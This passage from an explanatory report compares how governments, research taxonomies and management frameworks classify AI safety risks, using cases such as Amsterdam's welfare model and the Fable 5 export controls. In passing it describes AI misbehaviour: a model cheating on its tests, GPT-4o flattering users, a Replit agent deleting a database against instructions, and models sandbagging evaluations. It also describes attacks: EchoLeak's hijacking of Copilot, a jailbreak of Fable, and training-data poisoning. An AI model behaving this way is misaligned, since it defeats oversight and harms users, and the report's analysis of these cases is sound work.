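- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

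The first draft of the code, in November 2024, put discrimination on the compulsory list if it was illegal and large-scale. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a second list of risks for developers to consider. The final code keeps a version of this arrangement. Developers have to look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, and should take into account matters including discrimination, privacy and non-consensual intimate images. If a developer finds no systemic risk of this kind, it does not have to analyse these matters further.

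The legal argument for the change is that the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas small models can also discriminate, as Amsterdam's did. But the same definition includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, and a single biased model could affect millions of decisions if thousands of companies used it. The Act also addresses discrimination through separate rules for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and welfare. Because these rules apply mainly to particular uses, a fault in the underlying model may be noticed only after many companies have built products on it.

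The choice affects which risks a company must assess in full. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the code. Sexualised images of real people are not among the four compulsory risks, so the chapter would have required xAI to consider them but not automatically to assess them in full.

### One word in China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials do not have to choose between them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee and its partners released in September 2025, has a correspondingly wide scope. It groups risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its use, or the wider consequences of that use. The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

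Faulty data and biased models belong to the first group, and cyberattacks to the second. The third includes effects on employment and the environment, along with ethical risks such as deeper social prejudice and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, so the boundary that Kyle drew in London is missing here. The first version, from 2024, went further and listed a future loss of human control under ethics, the opposite of the usual Western arrangement.

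A wide definition does not necessarily protect individuals better. *Anquan* also covers the stability of the state. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require developers to prevent discrimination, but the same article also requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the government. Chinese regulators treat control over speech as part of their job, whereas Kyle excluded freedom of speech from his institute's work so that scientists would not have to judge it.

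### An order about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. President Donald Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities. It also orders agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

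Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, places the 30 days before public release, but under the order's wording they could begin earlier. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the president had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after companies objected.

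The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House also denied conducting AI model oversight, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking. CAISI's list from a year earlier was broader and included biological and chemical weapons. The threshold would also not cover an extremely persuasive or sycophantic model, however many people used it.

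### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside the US as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein calls the restriction the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

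The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both had demonstrated a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards and made a "cyber weapon" possible. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. Outsiders could do little to check either account because the letter did not describe the technical evidence.

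The legal basis was uncertain too. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts, because the user sees only the reply, not the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that a rival might collect enough replies to train an imitation. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nearly all foreigners. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

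The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the settlement as a private one that gives the next company no guidance.

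On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. R Street, which usually takes a different view of regulation, also describes the June directive as the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. One forced withdrawal and one request do not yet amount to a licensing system with rules, but a developer would be unwise to treat the next request as optional.

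The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

### What a national-security definition includes and omits

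The table compares the risks that five of these documents name. A risk marked "not named" may still receive some attention in practice.

| Risk | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute, 2025 | CAISI, 2025 | EU code, 2025 | US order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compulsory | Yes, and sets the threshold |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compulsory | Not named |
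| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not named | Compulsory | Not named |
| Manipulation | Yes | Not named | Foreign influence only | Compulsory | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Excluded as a focus | Not named | To be considered | Not named |

Cyberattacks are the only risk that all five include. They have an identifiable opponent, they threaten the state as well as its citizens, and governments already employ people who understand them. Involving security agencies also makes practical sense for weapons and cyberattacks because, as the British government pointed out in 2023, some tests for these risks require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them.

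A national-security definition works less well for harm that no adversary causes. GPT-4o's flattery may have affected a great many people, but no foreign power or criminal caused it. Smart Check wrongly flagged welfare applicants, but an official looking for threats to the Netherlands would have had no reason to investigate it. Consumer, privacy and equality law can deal with such cases, but usually after the harm has happened. The UK institute in its 2023 form might have found some of them earlier.

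It also changes who is protected and from whom. The June letter separated people by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. If Anthropic had been able to apply the letter exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign engineers lost access. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the models' weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments also lost access, although the model may have been important to their security.

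Secrecy is another drawback. Kyle said that the UK would share its test results on foreign and domestic models with allies but could not discuss them publicly, and the NSA's tests are classified. Publishing working instructions for a cyberattack would be dangerous, but keeping the threshold and the procedure secret is harder to justify. It prevents a company from checking whether officials have treated it like its competitors, and the public from knowing how much risk the government has accepted on its behalf.

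## How research frameworks divide up safety problems

Governments sort AI risks to decide what an institute may test or what a company must report. Researchers more often group problems that might share a solution. Their groupings also have practical effects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts.

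A framework can sort safety problems by cause, by harm, or by the stage at which someone has to act. Frameworks that sort by different criteria often put the same failure in different categories.

### Two early agendas

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partly to move the discussion from imagined superintelligent machines to faults that engineers could study in experiments. They dealt only with accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by "where in the process things went wrong", meaning the process of giving a machine a goal and having it learn, not the phases of its life cycle. They illustrated the problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

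The designer may give the robot the wrong goal. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. The designer may also know the right goal but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask someone about every object.

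Even with the right goal, a cleaning robot may learn from too little experience or the wrong kind. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens, which is called unsafe exploration. It might also use harsh factory cleaning products in an office because its training did not match the place where it works, a mismatch researchers call distributional shift.

These distinctions help an engineer choose a repair. More varied training examples should help with distributional shift, as with the car that brakes late in fog. But more training cannot correct a wrong goal, and would only have made Anthropic's experimental model better at cheating on its programming tests.

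Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy separately, as related subjects that other researchers were already studying. But their definition of an accident can include fairness problems. For example, a loan model that learns from unrepresentative records and rejects reliable borrowers does unexpected harm because of poorly chosen data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects that the original framework had missed.

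Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) grouped research by the kind of protection it offers. The four areas in their *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (ML stands for machine learning) are:

- Robustness, which helps a system withstand attackers and rare events.
- Monitoring, which helps people detect misuse and unexpected behaviour.
- Alignment, which gives a system goals that reflect human values.
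- Systemic safety, which deals with a system's surroundings, for example by using AI to defend the computers it runs on.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this agenda is broader than the 2016 one. In particular, this agenda includes attackers. It puts backdoors under monitoring, even though an attacker plants them, because the task is to find a hidden behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues still left privacy and fairness to neighbouring fields, though they also listed fairness among the values that researchers should teach to models.

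### Who means harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. It groups risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because this affects which defences will work.

- Misuse: a user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's intent. The main defence is to keep dangerous abilities away from such people.
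- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Developers can improve its training, and also restrict and monitor it as they would an employee they did not trust.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Ordinary safety engineering helps, such as testing and gradual release.
- Structural risks: harm results from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. The remedy may be a new institution or social norm.

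"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues say a system knows whatever is present in the model or its training process, even if the model could not put it into words. If a chatbot jokes about death without being told that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake, because the reason for the harm is outside the system. If part of a loan model marks down applicants from a minority, the reason is inside the system, so the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues also count sycophancy as misalignment.

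They argue that misalignment is a property of the system, so examining the model is enough to assess it for a given input, while assessing the other three areas requires knowing how people use the system. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows a limit to this argument. The same corrected model wrongly flagged men more often in tests and women more often in live use. Examining the model could explain each score, but the difference in wrongful flags between men and women also depended on who applied.

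Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Reducing one risk may increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a system that reliably serves its users' goals is more useful to malicious users. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

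### When researchers can act

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined the research agendas of governments, companies and academics and divided the work into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed. Its update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience includes repairing vulnerable infrastructure quickly and responding well to incidents.

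Under this scheme, one problem can require work in every area. For sycophancy, Casper and colleagues recommend that developers specify and measure the behaviour they want, and screen new models broadly for unknown risks. They also recommend trials of mental-health effects with a gradual rollout, monitoring to identify vulnerable users, and clear procedures for reporting incidents. The scheme is useful for planning research but awkward for counting risks, because sycophancy would be counted several times.

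The same paper describes the science of preventing sexual deepfakes as comparatively mature and presents standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles, which fits the Grok case.

### How harm arises

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the 2026 edition, malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks include risks to jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition had a broader scope and also listed bias as a malfunction and privacy as a systemic risk.

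Privacy did not fit neatly under systemic risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, describes that category as risks from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, but a single chatbot can leak a medical record. The response also stresses that reliability is different from safety. Grok, for example, was harmful because it so often did what its users asked.

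### Counting risks in the MIT repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collect existing classifications of AI risks and code every risk they find in them. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

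One classification sorts the risks by cause, and another sorts them by the kind of hazard or harm. The first covers who caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 had enough detail to be classified this way. The second has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
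| Who caused it? | AI 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Was it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

Existing frameworks list about 920 risks that arise after deployment, nearly five times the roughly 190 that arise before it. Even if every unclear case were counted as pre-deployment, 62% of the risks would still fall after deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that focusing too much on released systems could lead people to overlook dangers during development.

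The percentages measure attention in the literature, not how often harm happens or how serious it is. A risk listed in ten documents can count ten times. More importantly, the timing code records when a risk occurs, which may be long after the fault entered the system, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

Early decisions may matter much more than the 13% figure implies. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in development. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the report was about aircraft and measured decisions rather than risks.

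### Sorting the six cases

The table applies three of these schemes to the six cases. The case about agents has two rows because it includes both an accident and an attack. The works do not classify these incidents, so each placement is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Case | DeepMind, 2025 | International report, 2026 | MIT repository: cause | MIT repository: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
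| Planted documents | Misuse and misalignment | No obvious place | Human, intentional, before deployment | Privacy and security |
| Model that cheated on tests | Misalignment | Malfunction | AI, intent unclear, before deployment | AI system safety |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Misalignment | Malfunction or systemic risk | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human-computer interaction |
| Replit's deleted database | Mistake or misalignment | Malfunction | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI system safety |
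| EchoLeak | Closest to misuse | Partly malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Privacy and security |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Misalignment | Not covered | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Grok's sexualised images | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Malicious actors |

### Why the schemes disagree

Frameworks vary most in where they place unfairness, though their choices don't contradict each other. The 2025 international report sorts risks by how they arise, so it treats unfairness as a malfunction, since a biased answer is one way a system can go wrong. The MIT repository has a domain for discrimination because it classifies risks by what happens to people, whatever the cause. Shah and colleagues call unfairness misalignment because its cause lies in the model or its training. The 2026 report excludes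 it as outside its scope.

None of these categories deals well with the Participation Council's main objection, that the city should not screen every welfare applicant with an algorithm. The city intended to do this, and the model worked as intended. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so harm that a developer intends or knowingly accepts has no clear place in their scheme. Under these definitions, GPT-4o's sycophancy was misalignment if it was an accident, as OpenAI maintains, but not if it was a deliberate design choice, as one plaintiff alleges, even though users would have suffered the same harm.

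Attacks on AI systems are also hard to classify because they can resemble both misuse and misalignment. Someone who plants documents in training data has bad intentions, which suggests misuse, but may never use the model. The model then misbehaves because of its training, which suggests misalignment. The international report's chapter on malicious use mainly covers people who use AI to harm others, whereas poisoning is an attack on the AI itself. The EchoLeak attacker does both, hijacking Copilot to steal from the company that uses it.

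Whether the Replit deletion counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on what information the agent had. Lemkin had told it eleven times to change nothing, so it had the information it needed, and ignoring it would be misalignment. But if the agent treated the empty query results as evidence that there was no data to lose, the deletion looks more like a mistake. Outsiders cannot tell which it was without a full record of the agent's commands.

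GPT-4o's flattery could be classed as a malfunction, because the model gave worse answers, or as a systemic risk, because people came to depend on it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's human-computer interaction domain emphasises the dependence. The model that cheated on its tests is hard to classify by intent. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify whose goal. Cheating served the model's training goal but not the goal of a developer who wants working programs.

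The repository lists humiliating or sexual imagery in the same subdomain as fraud and scams, because in each case one person uses AI against another. Its privacy subdomain covers systems that obtain, leak or correctly infer sensitive information. Grok's fabricated pictures fall outside that description, so a lawyer who searched only under privacy could miss them, even though Canada's privacy commissioner found that they broke privacy law.

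### Which scheme suits which purpose

A developer choosing a defence usually needs to know what caused the problem. Knowing the intent behind it helps the developer judge whether to expect an opponent who adapts, but often isn't enough to determine the remedy. Replit's accident and the EchoLeak attack differ in intent, yet limited permissions would have helped with both. Grok and EchoLeak both involve people with bad intentions, but Grok needed a check on its pictures, while Copilot needed fewer permissions. The older scheme from Amodei and colleagues sometimes gives better guidance because it classifies problems by technical fault. It would group the cheating model with GPT-4o, since both had a flawed measure of success, and treat Smart Check's unrepresentative training cases as a source of distributional shift.

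Sorting problems by harm is better for identifying who might be harmed and which authority should respond. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The frameworks they studied cover only eight of the 24 on average, so a company that relies on one framework could easily miss a risk. A checklist would have prompted Amsterdam's developers to compare groups, though not necessarily parents with other applicants. It also gives little guidance on how to fix the problem, because discrimination can come from biased labels, unrepresentative data or the system's purpose.

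Dividing problems by stage is the most practical way to assign work, since different teams and companies are responsible for different stages. It can also reveal gaps in the rules, which is one use of the MIT researchers' review of governance documents. That review now covers more than 1,000 documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But giving each risk a single date hides too much. In all seven rows of the table above, the fault entered before release, yet the repository's timing code puts five of them after deployment. Seven incidents selected to illustrate different stages cannot show how common this is, but they do show why an incident database should record both where a fault entered and where it caused harm.

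Counting risks requires categories that different people apply in the same way. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks consistently, and several cells in the table above could reasonably be filled in differently. Until someone runs that test, the small difference between risks attributed to AI and to humans deserves little weight. The much larger difference between risks before and after deployment would probably remain even if coders disagreed about many of the risks.

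## How management frameworks assign safety work to each stage

Management frameworks try to settle who should prevent a failure, and when, by setting out the work an organisation should do at each stage of a system's life. A US framework covers almost every kind of AI risk, a British code covers security, and an EU code covers the most serious risks from the most capable models. AI companies have also written their own frameworks.

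### NIST's four functions

The US framework comes from the standards institute NIST. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation decides who is responsible for each risk, how much risk it will tolerate and how it will retire systems.
- Map: it describes the system's purpose, setting and likely effects on people, and makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.
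- Measure: it tests the system before release and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: it decides which risks to treat first, prepares for incidents and makes sure that someone can switch the system off.

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that looks for fractures in X-rays. Under govern, the hospital names a doctor to be responsible for the system and sets a limit on missed fractures. Under map, staff learn that the developer trained it on adults' X-rays, although a fifth of the hospital's patients are children. Under measure, they test it on children's X-rays and find that it misses too many fractures. Under manage, they restrict it to adults and check every month that nobody is using it on children.

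Governing continues throughout a system's life, and an organisation can return to the other three functions at any time, so the functions are not stages. NIST's *Audience* (2023) shows the stages in a diagram adapted from the OECD, which runs from planning and design, through data collection, model building and checking, to deployment and operation. NIST's version puts more emphasis than the OECD's on testing at every stage, and NIST recommends that the people who verify a model are not those who built it. The diagram has no stage for retirement, but the govern function includes procedures for withdrawing a system without increasing risks. Following them for GPT-4o would have meant considering the users who depended on it.

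NIST lists "safe", "secure and resilient", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the measure function has a separate item for each, so evaluators can see a bad result on one even when the others are good. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, could have passed on security and failed on fairness. The characteristics can also conflict. NIST notes that privacy techniques can make a system less accurate when data is scarce, which affects fairness. Testing can reveal this trade-off, but somebody still has to decide which characteristic matters more in that setting.

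NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and organisations can pick the parts they want. It is still the current version, but it now carries a notice that it is being revised. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This will probably affect the items on workforce diversity and perhaps the one on environmental impact. Bias is not on the list, so the fairness item may survive, although NIST currently explains fairness partly in terms of equity.

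### A British code that became a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) groups its 13 principles into five phases. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table gives one provision from each phase.

| Phase | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
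| Secure development | 5–9 | Record where and when the developer obtained public training data |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Tell users about the system's limitations and likely failures |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | Log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Securely delete data and configuration details |

The code's provision on training data is a realistic response to poisoning because it takes into account that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone reported an attack that used 250 planted documents, the developer could check its record of each page's address and collection date to see whether those pages were in its data, though the record would not have kept them out of the model.

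Some of the code's provisions would also have applied to OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, which made the model flattering, even though nobody attacked it. Companies that operate a system have to tell users before they update its model, but OpenAI had not announced this update. The code also recommends treating a major update as a new model and repeating the security tests, though these would probably have missed the flattery because it was not a security flaw.

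The UK government added the end-of-life principle after a public consultation. The principle covers the disposal or transfer of data and models, not the people who rely on a system, so a company could follow it and still withdraw a chatbot without warning. It also has little effect on open-weight models, because the developer can delete only its own copies.

The government took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which turned it into the standard EN 304 223. The standard has the same 13 principles and five phases as the code (ETSI, 2026). According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), ETSI adopted version 2.1.1 on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A separate ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system conforms, which should make it easier for customers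 to check a supplier's claims.

National adoption does not turn a standard into law. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's standard lists no underlying EU directive or regulation, so companies have to follow the standard only if a contract or another rule requires it.

### What the EU code requires before and after release

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out duties that begin well before a model is finished. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced general-purpose models.

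During development, a company has to write a safety and security framework and choose when to evaluate the model, for example after it has used a certain amount of computing power. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft. Before release, it identifies the systemic risks, tests the model for them, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company should not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The company explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

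After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and updates its assessment when something important changes. Once it learns that its model may have been involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show compliance in other ways. Following the code does not prove compliance either, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes elsewhere. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, get access to a model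 or order its recall.

### Company frameworks and capability thresholds

Many leading developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds. The company describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

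Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This caution is sensible when a test is unreliable and the possible harm is enormous, but it works only if the test gives some sign of the ability. If a model recognises the test and performs badly on purpose, the company may never apply the safeguards.

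Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare these levels to the grades that engineers use for safety functions. A grade in IEC 61508 sets the factor by which a function must reduce risk, and that factor is the same for every manufacturer. The company levels lack this consistency because each AI company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can revise them. Feakins and colleagues would like the industry to develop common standards for these thresholds and safeguards.

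Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of the commitments are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. The table compares the legal force of these documents.

| Document | Version | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 1.0, from 2023, under revision | Voluntary |
| UK security code | January 2025 | Voluntary |
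| ETSI standard | EN 304 223 V2.1.1, December 2025 | Voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary means of meeting binding duties |
| Company frameworks | Different for each company | Mostly voluntary promises |

### How a safety case works

An organisation that has done this work still has to convince someone that the system is safe enough. In several industries it does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and companies have since used them for aircraft, cars and offshore oil platforms.

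Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent is safe to use on customers' live databases. With invented numbers, a very short safety case could look like this:

- Claim: across the whole service, the agent will cause less than one permanent loss of customer data in 50 years.
- Evidence: in testing, the agent tried to delete live data once in every 10,000 sessions. The database refused 99 in 100 of these commands, and engineers restored deleted data from backups in 99 of 100 drills.
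- Argument: the service handles a million sessions a year, so the agent will attempt about 100 deletions. One will get through, and there is a 1% chance that the backup will then fail. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 databases a year, or one in a century.
- Assumption: a fault that lets the deletion through does not also damage the backup.

The claim depends heavily on the assumption. If the agent can erase the backups whenever it can erase the database, the expected loss rises 100-fold, to one database a year, even though all the evidence is still correct. This happened in the later accident, when a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups with a single command. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer ask who has checked it.

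Real safety cases are much longer, and engineers often draw them as diagrams that connect each claim to its evidence. They also need a standard for how much risk is acceptable. British regulators use the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is hard to apply to advanced AI. If a system has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm might count as infinitely severe, and multiplying likelihood by severity would no longer help anyone compare precautions.

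### The criticism that safety cases start too late

AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken up safety cases since 2024. Feakins and colleagues argue that these organisations use the term without following enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and they keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Safety cases for frontier AI are mainly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because its developer has tested it and found no serious problem.

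Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. An aeroplane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. For a language model, the equivalent decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object to limiting a safety case to catastrophes, which one influential framework, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues question whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches this level.

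Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on decisions about release, but they noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, which partly answers the criticism from Feakins and colleagues. Other researchers have proposed separate safety cases for stages such as pre-training. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate cases can miss how a decision at one stage affects another.

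Safety cases for AI have to rely more on tests than those for aircraft do, which could be an objection to comparing the two. An engineer can calculate roughly how much load a wing will bear from its design, but nobody can calculate how a language model will behave from its training plan. An AI safety case will therefore be less certain, but it should still cover the early decisions. OpenAI's tests found nothing seriously wrong with the April update to GPT-4o, so a safety case based on those tests would have supported the release. If the case had started with the earlier decisions, OpenAI would have had to explain why rewarding the model for users' approval would not teach it to flatter them.

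The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. People who have to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That should help, but a company that wants to release its product still has an incentive to argue that it is safe, so someone outside the company also needs to be able to reject the argument.

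### Rules about process and rules about results

Some rules in these frameworks require an organisation to carry out a task, and others require it to achieve an outcome. NIST's fairness item calls for the organisation to evaluate bias and document the results, so a report that finds severe bias would satisfy it. The safety item is stricter, because the organisation has to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, much as companies under the EU code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The grades in IEC 61508 leave a manufacturer less freedom.

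Rules about process are useful when nobody knows what a good result would be, and an inspector can check compliance by reading records. But an organisation can follow every step and still do harm. Rules about results avoid this problem only if someone can measure the result. A limit on the number of delusions a chatbot causes, for instance, would be of little use while researchers cannot tell which ones it caused. The result must also be possible. A regulator could not sensibly require a model to satisfy every fairness measure at once, because some of them conflict.

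A rule can also require a particular design, as the British code does by limiting an agent's permissions. An inspector can check whether an agent's account is able to delete live data more easily than estimate how often the agent will try. But such a rule protects only against the faults its writers had in mind, and it may not suit the next generation of systems.

### Amsterdam's welfare model under each framework

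Amsterdam had no obligation to follow a voluntary American framework, and NIST published version 1.0 only a few months before the live pilot. If the city had used the framework from the start, staff would have had to consider, under the map function, whether the training data was suitable and representative. If they had done so carefully, they would probably have seen before training began how much the old cases differed from ordinary applications, and therefore the danger of setting the threshold too low.

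At the testing stage, NIST would have required an evaluation of fairness. The city did one and found the bias against people without Dutch citizenship. But NIST doesn't specify which groups to compare or which measure to use, so the city could have met the requirement without checking for bias against parents. NIST also asks organisations to test under conditions similar to real use, which was the purpose of the pilot. The manage function then requires a decision about whether the system achieves its purpose and should proceed. In November 2023, the city decided to stop. NIST's framework would therefore probably have led to the same outcome, possibly sooner and at lower cost.

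NIST's framework would not have settled the Participation Council's objection to screening every applicant. Its map function includes deciding whether an AI system is needed at all. NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI, and to collect and consider the views of people outside the development team. But the framework does not give the people affected a veto, so the city could have listened, recorded the objection and continued.

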